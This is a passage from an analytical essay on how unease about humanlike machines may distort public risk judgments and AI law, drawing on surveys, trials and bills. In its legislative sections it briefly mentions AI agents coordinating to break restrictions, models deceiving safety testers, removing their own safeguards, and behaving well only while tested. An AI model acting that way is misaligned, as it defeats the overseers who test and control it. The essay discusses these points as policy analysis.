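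Both sets of results can therefore hold, with robots reducing prejudice in some situations and fear for jobs increasing hostility in others. The size of either effect is uncertain because many of the experimental differences only just reached statistical significance, and such results often shrink or disappear when researchers repeat a study. The experiments on generosity, objectification and hierarchy also share authors and some materials, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests.

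The preference for hierarchy is compatible with either outcome. For example, a person can feel closer to all of humanity and still want a workplace with clear ranks.

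## When the reaction distorts judgments of risk

A person can dislike androids without making a factual mistake. They may value belonging to a distinct human group and regret losing that distinction, even to machines that hurt nobody. This regret leads to error only if it changes their answer to a factual question, such as how likely a machine is to injure someone.

Distinctiveness threat distorts a person's judgment of risk when it leads them to respond to a cue that is uninformative about harm, or to ignore one that is informative. A cue is informative if it is more or less common among dangerous systems than among safe ones. By this definition, how frightened a person is does not determine whether their judgment is distorted.

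The definition covers estimates of risk, not decisions about precautions. A $1 million safety test that reliably prevents $100 million of damage from a dangerous system is worth its cost when the system has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Someone who wants every humanlike robot tested may therefore be judging the risk accurately.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. A person who knows nothing else about one of these systems should put its chance of being dangerous at 10%.

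The person then hears the system speak in a humanlike voice. If 40% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones have such a voice, 40 of the 400 systems with one are dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 10% no matter how unsettling the voice is.

Suppose instead that the person learns the system is autonomous, and that autonomy is three times as common among dangerous systems (60%) as among safe ones (20%). Then 60 of the 100 dangerous systems and 180 of the 900 safe ones are autonomous, so the estimate should rise to 60 out of 240, or 25%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer faster. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

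| What the person learns | Dangerous systems that fit | Safe systems that fit | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It has a humanlike voice | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| It is autonomous | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| It is not autonomous | 40 | 720 | 5% |

Raising the estimate to 25% after hearing the voice is an error, and so is staying at 10% after learning that the system is autonomous. Overreacting to a relevant cue is also an error. An estimate of 60% would make sense only if autonomy were 13.5 times as common among dangerous systems as among other systems. Denial may be the most serious mistake in the table, because someone who refuses to believe that the system is autonomous will estimate the risk at 5% when the correct figure is 25%.

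Real cues often occur together, which makes errors harder to identify. Suppose that half of the autonomous systems have humanlike voices but only a quarter of the others do. A humanlike voice is then weak evidence of autonomy, and hearing one should raise the estimate from 10% to about 13%. Once the person knows whether the system is autonomous, the voice should no longer change the estimate. Many participants in the Corion experiments seem to have reasoned this way when they assumed that a sentient AI was also autonomous. An experiment therefore provides much better evidence of distortion if researchers tell participants what the machine can do and vary only how human it seems, as they tried to do in the film experiment with the android and the humanoid.

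Experiments like these can show that the wrong cue changed people's judgments of risk, but not how much those judgments should have changed in response to the right one. This is because participants gave ratings rather than probabilities, and nobody knows how common autonomy is among dangerous systems.

### How unease could become an estimate of danger

Unease could raise people's estimates of risk if they judge danger by how they feel. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. It calls reliance on feelings the affect heuristic. A person asked how dangerous an android is may instead answer the easier question of how they feel about it. Someone who finds the android disturbing would then call it dangerous without having learned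 anything about what it does.

The main evidence for the affect heuristic is that the riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is, even though a useful technology can be very dangerous or quite safe. If people base both judgments on one good or bad feeling about the technology, changing their opinion of the risk should also change their opinion of the benefit.

Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000, and *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read descriptions that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. Reading about high risks made the technologies seem less beneficial,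 and reading about high benefits made them seem less risky. Contrary to the prediction, reading that the benefits were low did not make the technologies seem riskier.

Efendic and colleagues stress that neither experiment shows feelings cause the effect. Some participants may have taken "beneficial" to mean "good on balance", in which case news of a serious risk should lower their rating. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found the same inverse relationship across several areas of life and ways of asking the question. Its strength was related to people's capacity for cognitive reflection, or stopping to question an intuitive answer.

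The link between seeing more risk and seeing less benefit also appears in opinions about AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of them. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). One would expect this difference if the public relied more on a general feeling about AI, though the study did not measure feelings directly.

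Grundke's competition experiments fit the affect heuristic less well. People who lost to a machine felt more threatened by it but also thought it more useful. If the bad feeling had driven their judgment, they should have thought it less useful. They had just watched the machine win, and that evidence may have outweighed the feeling. If so, unease should distort judgments most when people have little other evidence, such as when they see only a photograph.

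Psychometric researchers ask people to rate hazards on many characteristics, then work out which ones go with high perceived risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987) and argued that well-intended safety policies may fail if officials do not understand how the public thinks. Dread proved to be one of the best predictors of perceived risk. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) adds novelty and controllability, and places AI, a less familiar danger than traffic, high on novelty and low on perceived controllability.

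A humanlike machine could do badly on all three, because it is new, seems to have a will of its own, and can fill people with dread. Machines that people cannot stop are more dangerous, and a new machine has a short safety record. But dread is evidence of danger only if something dangerous about the machine caused it. Distinctiveness threat would therefore distort a judgment of risk if it increased dread by itself, or if it made a controllable machine seem hard to control. Brauner and colleagues did not ask whether any of their 71 developments blurred the boundary between humans and machines, so their study can't show how often this distortion happens.

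### Too much fear of machines that seem human

In the research on robots, the clearest case of excessive fear comes from the film experiment, where a highly capable android gave people a greater sense of realistic threat than an equally capable humanoid did. Companion chatbots, which companies design to act like friends or partners, are a more practical case. Critics worry that they are addictive and draw users away from other people.

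*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested some of these worries by randomly assigning people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming. Expecting the companion to be more addictive because it behaves like a person would therefore have been a mistake for this group.

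The trial does not show that companions are safe. Loneliness had not led its participants to seek out a companion, and an average over 183 people gives little information about rare but serious harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 reported without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports have no comparison group. Fear of companions may be too high for the typical user but too low for a few vulnerable ones.

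*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that comes close to testing the invented example of the humanlike voice. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. When the researchers held daily use constant, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed.

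On that comparison, a humanlike voice is not a sign of harm. But the comparison holds use constant, so it leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking. Voice made people use the chatbot more (an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text), and heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users, who had the worst results with the neutral voice. A worried parent would learn more from how long a teenager uses a chatbot than from how human it sounds.

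### Too little fear of machines without a face

Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets welfare payments has no face, voice or apparent feelings. It can treat thousands of people unfairly without making anyone feel that humans are less special, so a person who relied on distinctiveness threat to notice risks would get no warning.

The survey by Brauner and colleagues may show this distortion. Members of the public thought it more likely than experts did that AI will destroy humanity, escape human control and make people lonely. Experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI will favor certain groups of people. Perhaps the public pictured machines as rivals or companions, while the experts pictured ordinary software with biased data. But news and films could explain the difference without any feeling of threat, and the experts may be wrong about the larger dangers.

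People can also overlook the risks of systems that don't work. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) criticizes much of the research on AI risk perception for assuming that AI tools function correctly. A medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose can kill a patient, even though it is hardly a rival to human intelligence.

Denying a machine's abilities leads to the same error in a different way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of relevant beliefs among 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Participants said whether an AI would need subjective experience, defined as the ability to perceive and feel things from a viewpoint of one's own, to do various tasks as well as a skilled human.

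| Task | Public: AI would need subjective experience | Researchers: AI would need subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Act as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Chat convincingly online | 31% | 21% |

People who believe that therapists must have feelings, and that machines have none, will conclude that no machine can do a therapist's job. They may then see no reason to worry that therapists will lose work, or that a chatbot could use a therapist's skills to manipulate people. The belief is not necessarily defensive, since many people think good therapy requires a therapist who really cares. It would look more like motivated denial if people held it more firmly after reading about AI's successes, or applied it mainly to their own profession.

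### What the gap between researchers and the public means

Dreksler and colleagues also asked both groups about the dangers and regulation of AI systems with subjective experience. Each person saw a random half of the 14 statements, so about 380 members of the public and 260 researchers responded to each one.

| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Public agreeing | Researchers agreeing |
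|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66% | 41% |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems | 59% | 46% |
| Developers should never build them | 41% | 17% |
| Governments should ban them | 31% | 15% |

The public was more worried than researchers and more willing to restrict these systems. The median person in each group put the chance that such a system will exist by 2050 at 50%, so different forecasts can't explain the gap. A better explanation, based on the earlier table, is that people who think a machine needs subjective experience to act as a judge or write a complex book may assume that a machine with subjective experience is very capable, and therefore dangerous. That inference would be sensible, but fewer researchers accept its premise. Nobody has tested whether the same individuals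 hold both beliefs.

Where the public's answers differ from the researchers', the public is not necessarily wrong. Publishing papers on machine learning does not make someone an expert on consciousness, accidents or law. The researchers also disagreed with one another, with 41% supporting immediate regulation and 40% opposing it. Those who build AI may themselves be biased, because their careers depend on it and they would have to follow the rules. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, and their views may differ from those of the rest.

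The public sample came from Prolific, whose users see less risk in AI than Americans in general do, so the real gap may be wider.

People who know more about AI do not always fear it less. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. They also cite a survey from about a decade ago in which a third of AI experts expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be bad or extremely bad.

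Whether governments should act is partly a question of values. The two groups differed almost twice as much over regulation as over danger, which suggests that they disagreed about more than the facts. In the German survey, perceived benefits influenced the experts' overall opinion of AI about three times as much as perceived risks did, and the public's about twice as much. No measurement could show which ratio is correct, and a person who expects to bear the harm and see little of the profit has good reason to give risk more weight.

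Researchers' opinions deserve more weight on questions they can check in their work, such as whether a system can already do a given task. Whether an AI needs feelings to write a good book is closer to that kind of question than whether governments should regulate AI.

### Could the reaction be a useful warning?

Humans can control other animals and most of their surroundings because they can plan, persuade and cooperate. A machine that acquires these abilities could compete for that control. Someone who feels that the boundary between humans and machines is disappearing may have noticed an important change before they can say what harm it will do. On this view, distinctiveness threat is a possible warning worth investigating, even though it doesn't identify the specific danger.

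The argument is convincing for humanlike ability, but much less so for humanlike style. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, showed how easily designers can change the style alone. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with the same language model, GPT-4o. The most humanlike version was called Alex in English, used slang and emojis, varied its response speed and asked friendly questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and was brief and factual. An observer could learn nothing from the version on the screen about how powerful the model was or how well people could control it.

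Participants seem to have understood this. They rated the friendlier version as more humanlike, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but not as more intelligent, competent or conscious. The researchers did not ask how dangerous it seemed, so unease could still have affected how dangerous participants thought it was. In the experiments on robots and on Corion, people became more worried about autonomous machines, as expected if the reaction tracks loss of control. But hearing that robots could outperform humans made viewers of the film more worried only if the robot also looked human.

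Reacting to appearance is easier to defend when the risk is deception. A voice that passes for human helps a criminal impersonate a customer's bank, so such voices may be more common among systems used for fraud. In the invented example, a humanlike voice could be three times as common among fraudulent systems but no more common among systems that resist being turned off. The person on the phone would then have good reason to suspect a scam, but no added reason to think the machine might escape human control.

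Critics also fear that people will trust humanlike machines too much, even when they know they are talking to a machine. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to a chatbot, with real rewards at stake. People entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the analysis ruled out all but small differences. They did send more messages to the most humanlike version. Results varied between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less in one humanlike version, but each version had only about 100 users per country. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, and a lonely person asking for financial advice might react differently. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment did not test deception.

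A chatbot that impersonated a real person stopped seeming eerie when people were told it was a machine. In the photograph experiments, however, androids seemed the most harmful even to people who knew they were robots, which suggests that deception wasn't the main worry. These people may have worried that androids could fool others, but that doesn't easily explain why they also thought androids were more likely to control humans.

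The last defense of the reaction is that people can lose bargaining power when they become less distinctive. A school has to pay a teacher well if nobody else can do the job. Once a machine can do it, the school can refuse a raise even if it never buys the machine. Becoming less distinctive is itself the harm to the teacher, so the feeling of lost distinctiveness is accurate. The same may apply to status, which often depends on being good at something rare.

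A reaction that tracks this loss should depend on what machines can do and how cheaply they do it, not on whether they look human. Grundke's experiments partly support this, since losing to an AI with no body raised people's fear for their status at work, though by less than losing to a robot did. The stronger reaction of technologically informed people to news about their own kind of job also fits. The extra fear of androids does not fit, because a program without a face can weaken a teacher's position just as much as an android can.

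Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking people how likely specific harms are, then removing one danger at a time. Learning that an android always identifies itself as a machine should lower people's estimates of the chance of fraud but not of job losses. Learning that it has a reliable off switch should lower their estimates of the chance that it escapes control. If their answers changed in this way, their unease would contain useful information about risk. If they still expected every kind of harm as long as the machine looked human, its appearance would be distorting their judgment.

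## How the reaction could bias democratic decisions about AI

A law based on a mistaken judgment of risk affects people who never shared that judgment. Suppose many voters find humanlike machines disturbing and elect a politician who promises to restrict them. The resulting law might restrict friendly chatbots but ignore software that wrongly stops people's welfare payments. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, but nobody appears to have traced distinctiveness threat from a voter's reaction to a statute. Existing laws that enforce the distinction between humans and machines usually serve other purposes too, such as preventing fraud, protecting children and making sure somebody pays for damage.

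### From public feeling to law

Dramatic incidents help legislators notice problems. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI models. Its sponsors unveiled it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving its own models. Lawmakers rarely draft a bill in a few days, so the incident may have drawn attention to an existing plan rather than inspired a new one.

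Such incidents concern loss of control, a realistic threat, but politicians can describe them in ways that also make machines seem human. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that worked together to break the company's restrictions, and quotes their messages, including "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The security failure would have been just as serious if the agents had exchanged strings of numbers, but the quotation makes them sound like excited conspirators. An equally harmful failure by a program that sends no such messages might get less attention. This is plausible, but no study seems to have compared the two cases.

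Campaign wording could also bias decisions about AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders spoke at a conference on AI legislation called the Pro-Human Assembly, a name that suggests humans are one side in a contest. President Trump prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Experiments give little reason to expect large effects from wording alone. Describing AI with humanlike verbs hardly changed readers' beliefs about it, and Americans were no more likely to want careful management of "robots" than of "AI". But participants in these experiments saw the wording only once, while a campaign repeats its slogans for months and associates them with a party.

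A politician's party may influence voters more than the politician's words. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, cite research in which people adopted the positions of their own party's politicians on polarized issues. A candidate who describes AI as an assault on humanity may therefore help create the public feeling they claim to be responding to.

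There is better evidence that legislators respond to what they believe voters want, though it doesn't concern AI. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a proposed tax rebate and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Without such information, politicians can badly misjudge what voters want. Broockman and Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) found that American state politicians thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were.

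Politicians' statements about AI offer some clues to what they believe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much tougher policy. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) quotes Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the issue.

Even a legislator with accurate polls can misread why people answered as they did. A poll may find that a large majority wants AI kept "under human control", but that result doesn't show why they want it, so a representative may choose the interpretation that supports a bill already prepared.

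A statute has to define the systems it covers, and that definition can correct voters' bias or preserve it. Lawyers and committees could turn vague unease about androids into a sensible rule on safety tests. A well-founded fear of losing control could also produce a law that covers the wrong machines. The text of a law is therefore better evidence of whether a rule is misdirected than the public mood behind it.

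### What local officials think

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the gap between the parties halved.

| Officials who thought AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
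| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good (37%) or bad (35%), but by 2023 pessimists outnumbered optimists by 55% to 22%. A chatbot that writes like a person could have caused this shift by making them feel that humans were less special, or by teaching them what AI can do. A year of news about job losses and disinformation would have had a similar effect, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

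The officials' specific worries had little to do with AI's resemblance to humans. Most expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%) and weaker data security (64%). The most popular policy was stricter data privacy (80%), which mainly concerns software that doesn't resemble a person. Fewer officials supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%) or checks for bias in hiring software (52%). The strong support for data privacy suggests that officials were not neglecting AI that doesn't resemble people.

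Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do, so the party gap probably reflects views about government more than expectations about AI. Only 30% of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Officials with little information may rely more on feelings, as research on the affect heuristic suggests, or may follow their party or copy another town's rules.

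These officials do not write federal law, though Hatz and colleagues note that Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law. The survey also recorded officials' own opinions rather than their beliefs about what voters want, so that step in the argument remains untested.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons although they are not human. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that rules out personhood for AI, and Utah passed one in 2024.

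What these laws cover besides AI suggests that they may have come from opposition to legal rights for nature, although they resemble a defense of human uniqueness. Idaho's law also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's covers bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Campaigners in several countries have sought legal rights for rivers and forests, which gives lawmakers who oppose them an obvious reason to write such a list. Concern about the boundary between humans and machines would not explain why natural features are included. The laws may still express a belief that humans rank above everything else, but a person can hold that belief without feeling threatened by AI. Neither law takes personhood away from companies, so the laws do not strictly separate humans from everything else.

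Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, more clearly reflects mixed motives. As introduced, it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. The marriage ban protects little besides human status, because a person who "marries" a chatbot harms nobody. The clauses on property and management have a practical purpose, because if an AI system could own a business, its creators might try to leave it with the debts. The bill would also make people answerable for harm their AI systems cause, a provision that would work as well without the statement about sentience.

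In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because they thought manufacturers would escape liability.

Pope Leo XIV made a related argument to AI scientists on October 30, 2026, warning that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the warning under the headline that machines are instruments, not persons.

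That headline is a claim about the boundary between humans and machines, and a person may accept it for religious reasons. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose an AI agent approves a drug that kills patients. If the agent is a legal person, the company that built it can argue that the agent made the decision and should pay, even though the agent has no money and does not fear prison. The problem would be the same whether the agent was conscious or had no humanlike qualities at all.

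Leo applied the same principle to weapons. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that his main concern was keeping people responsible for consequential decisions, and that he wanted effective human oversight of any that affect life, freedom or the use of force. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended the speech, endorses its five central points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

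A critic can reply that personhood need not free anyone from liability. Lawmakers could require an AI system to carry insurance, or hold its developer liable as well, much as courts can sometimes hold directors liable for a company's actions. The danger therefore depends on how a law is written, but it remains unclear what personhood would add if the developer has to pay anyway.

The argument from responsibility is also weaker against machine rights than against machine liability. Many countries protect animals from cruelty without holding them responsible for anything, and a government could do the same for machines if it had good evidence that they suffer. In that case, only a belief about what machines are could justify refusing to protect them.

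### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that users know they are dealing with AI. The Act set this requirement to begin on August 2, 2026. Its preamble refers to the risks of impersonation and deception.

The exceptions in Article 50 show that its main target is deception. A company doesn't have to tell users they are talking to an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act also requires labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A law meant to keep human and machine writing apart would have required the label even then. Article 50 also allows a chatbot to joke or have a human name, as long as users know it is an AI.

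Disclosure can remove unease that comes from being fooled, as it did with the chatbot that impersonated a real person, but it will do little to reassure someone who objects to AI resembling people at all.

Requiring AI labels can prevent deception, but it can also lead readers to underrate good work. People rated identical poems and stories lower when they thought ChatGPT had written them. The protection is clearly worth this drawback when a caller claims to be from a bank, but the case for a label is weaker for an accurate weather report.

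Lawmakers can also target fraud directly. Steptoe (2026), a law firm's list of federal AI bills, includes an Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act and a bill that would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Lawmakers can pursue both aims without taking a view on human uniqueness. For example, a forged government photograph of a flooded bridge can mislead people even if it shows no people.

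### Rules on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues. In California, companies must remind users they know to be minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

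The main motive for the chatbot rules is safety, especially for children. The suicide procedures would make sense for a search engine too. Repeatedly stating that the chatbot isn't human is closer to defending the boundary between humans and machines, although it may help a confused user. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, loneliness was associated with heavy use rather than with a humanlike voice. This supports reminders to take a break more than reminders that the chatbot isn't human, though lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

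A law on AI companions would be misdirected if it covered every friendly chatbot but left out a cold one that gives teenagers dangerous advice. According to a summary from her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal proposal covers both chatbots and companion services, and a separate section sets up a program to evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. This separation lets lawmakers protect children from a chatbot without having to claim that it poses those dangers.

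### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, an AI system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

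The definition based on disempowerment is about danger, but the one based on performance compares machines with humans, so it could appeal to people who want humans to remain the most intelligent beings even if machines are safe. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only "match" human performance. Distinctiveness threat should begin when machines match humans, whereas the argument about control is strongest when machines surpass them. But a system only as able as a person could also be dangerous if a company ran a million copies of it, so the earlier wording is weak evidence of the sponsors' motives.

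The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call and a critical opinion piece in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), together name five of the six characteristics on the list.

| Precursor trait | Why it could be dangerous | Resemblance to humans |
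|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Systems may improve faster than people can test them | Matches a skilled human job |
| Getting around restrictions to hack computers | Can cause damage or help a system escape | Little |
| Improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Could help someone kill many people | Little |
| Deceiving humans | Can hide faults from safety testers | People associate lying with having a mind |
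| Modifying its own functions | Could remove safeguards | Almost none, since people can't rewrite their own brains |

All five are clearly connected to danger, and a system could have most of them without seeming human. None concerns a face, a voice or feelings, so the list gives little support to the idea that unease about human uniqueness shaped the bill. The stated motives also concern human control of AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Sanders' fear that such a system "could act independently of human control", and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both the US bill and a British one to the same fear.

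A trait can be connected to danger and still be a poor way to identify dangerous systems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that all of the dangerous ones can deceive people, but so can 90% of the 900 safe ones. Then 910 systems can deceive people, and only 11% of them are dangerous, compared with 10% of all systems. Suppose instead that 30% of the dangerous systems can help design weapons, but only 1% of the safe ones can. Then 39 systems can help design weapons, and 30 of them, or 77%, are dangerous. The real proportions are unknown, but a ban on every system that can deceive people could cover many harmless ones, such as a companion that pretends to be lonely or a program that bluffs at poker.

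Reason also criticizes the bill as too broad. Its article points out that the sponsors say current models can hack computers and automate AI research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. The sponsors might accept that, since they also want to pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, which would at least focus on one way people could lose control.

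Another bill targets traits that resemble human qualities much more closely. The Office of Rep. Sherman describes an AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, which would fund ways to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI. Researchers can test whether a program copies itself to another computer, but "ambition" is harder to define, and there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

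Self-awareness can matter for safety in a narrower sense, because a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only until the test ends. The bill would be better targeted if it named that ability. Still, a mistake in this bill would do less harm than one in the Sanders bill, which could send people to prison, while a badly chosen research topic would waste money.

### Whether people may legislate for human distinctiveness

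Some opponents of identity-driven regulation argue that it wastes effort. Legislators have limited time, inspectors have limited budgets, and a company that spends money making a robot look less human can't spend that money testing whether it injures people. Voters may also believe the problem has been solved, and in the worst case a country could ban charming machines without regulating dangerous ones.

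How much this matters depends on whether rules about human resemblance compete with rules about safety. If Congress can pass only one AI law in a decade, a symbolic law could crowd out a useful one. But public anger about AI companions might also help pass a package that includes safety tests, as Blackburn's proposal would allow. No study has measured whether resemblance rules displace safety rules.

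The other side argues that a law can be justified even if it prevents no measurable harm. Citizens pay to preserve old buildings and forbid people to sell their organs, partly because they think some things should not become ordinary goods. They may also want a human judge to sentence criminals even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. On this view, calling such a wish irrational mistakes a value for a false belief and serves the interests of companies that would rather not be regulated.

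Bioethicists had a similar argument about cloning. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), Leon Kass defended revulsion at human cloning as a possible sign of moral knowledge that people can't fully put into words. Martha Nussbaum answered this kind of argument in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), where she wrote that disgust is an unreliable basis for law because societies have often directed it at minorities. Her objection has less force when the target is a machine that can't suffer, but it matters more if a rule also affects people, such as a disabled person who relies on a humanlike robot for help.

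The charge that talk of irrational fear serves industry is sometimes fair, but it doesn't show whether a particular fear is accurate. The industry isn't united either. Cappelletti reports that leaders of AI companies have called for more government oversight and that several employees of leading companies endorsed the Sanders bill. Some arguments against the ban also don't depend on dismissing anyone's feelings. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls the ban a mistake because advanced AI could speed up medical research and lower costs, while accepting that it raises real questions.

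The two sides disagree less about some laws than it first appears. A town that allows only humans to serve as judges can say openly that it values human judgment, and residents can decide whether slower courts are worth it. The objection is stronger if officials say that human judges are safer when the evidence suggests otherwise. Residents can't weigh the value they place on human judgment against its drawbacks if officials present it as a fact about safety.

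### Possible remedies

Lawmakers could reduce the influence of appearance by basing rules on what a system can do in tests. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to CongressDocket, it covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations and addresses incidents such as loss of control, weaponization and scheming. The pause in the Sanders bill starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

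These numbers measure computing power rather than capability. They aren't affected by how people feel about a robot's face, but they can miss a specialized tool that needs little computing power to help design a virus. Developers can also get more ability from the same number of operations as training methods improve. Tests of specific abilities would avoid both problems, provided systems can't behave differently when they recognize a test.

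Capability thresholds should make decisions about individual systems less biased, because an android and a faceless program with the same test results would face the same rules. But the choice of tests could still be biased. For example, a legislature worried about machines that rival humans might order tests of planning and persuasion and forget to check welfare software for unfair decisions. There is no direct evidence yet that writing these thresholds into law leads to better choices than other approaches.

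Pollsters can easily use neutral wording, but the experiments suggest that changing "thinks" to "processes" would make little difference. Pictures deserve more attention, since the type of robot in a photograph or film affected people's answers in several experiments. A pollster could show some respondents an android, others a data center and the rest no picture, then compare their answers about safety rules. Asking about particular rules and making people choose between competing goals would help legislators more, though.

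Deliberation gives people more time and information. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefings and let them discuss the subject in small groups, then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on generative AI for Meta in 2023, with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought chatbots could be humanlike as long as people knew they were dealing with AI, which is close to Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Meta had an interest in that result. People who had only watched an alarming film about androids might have answered differently.

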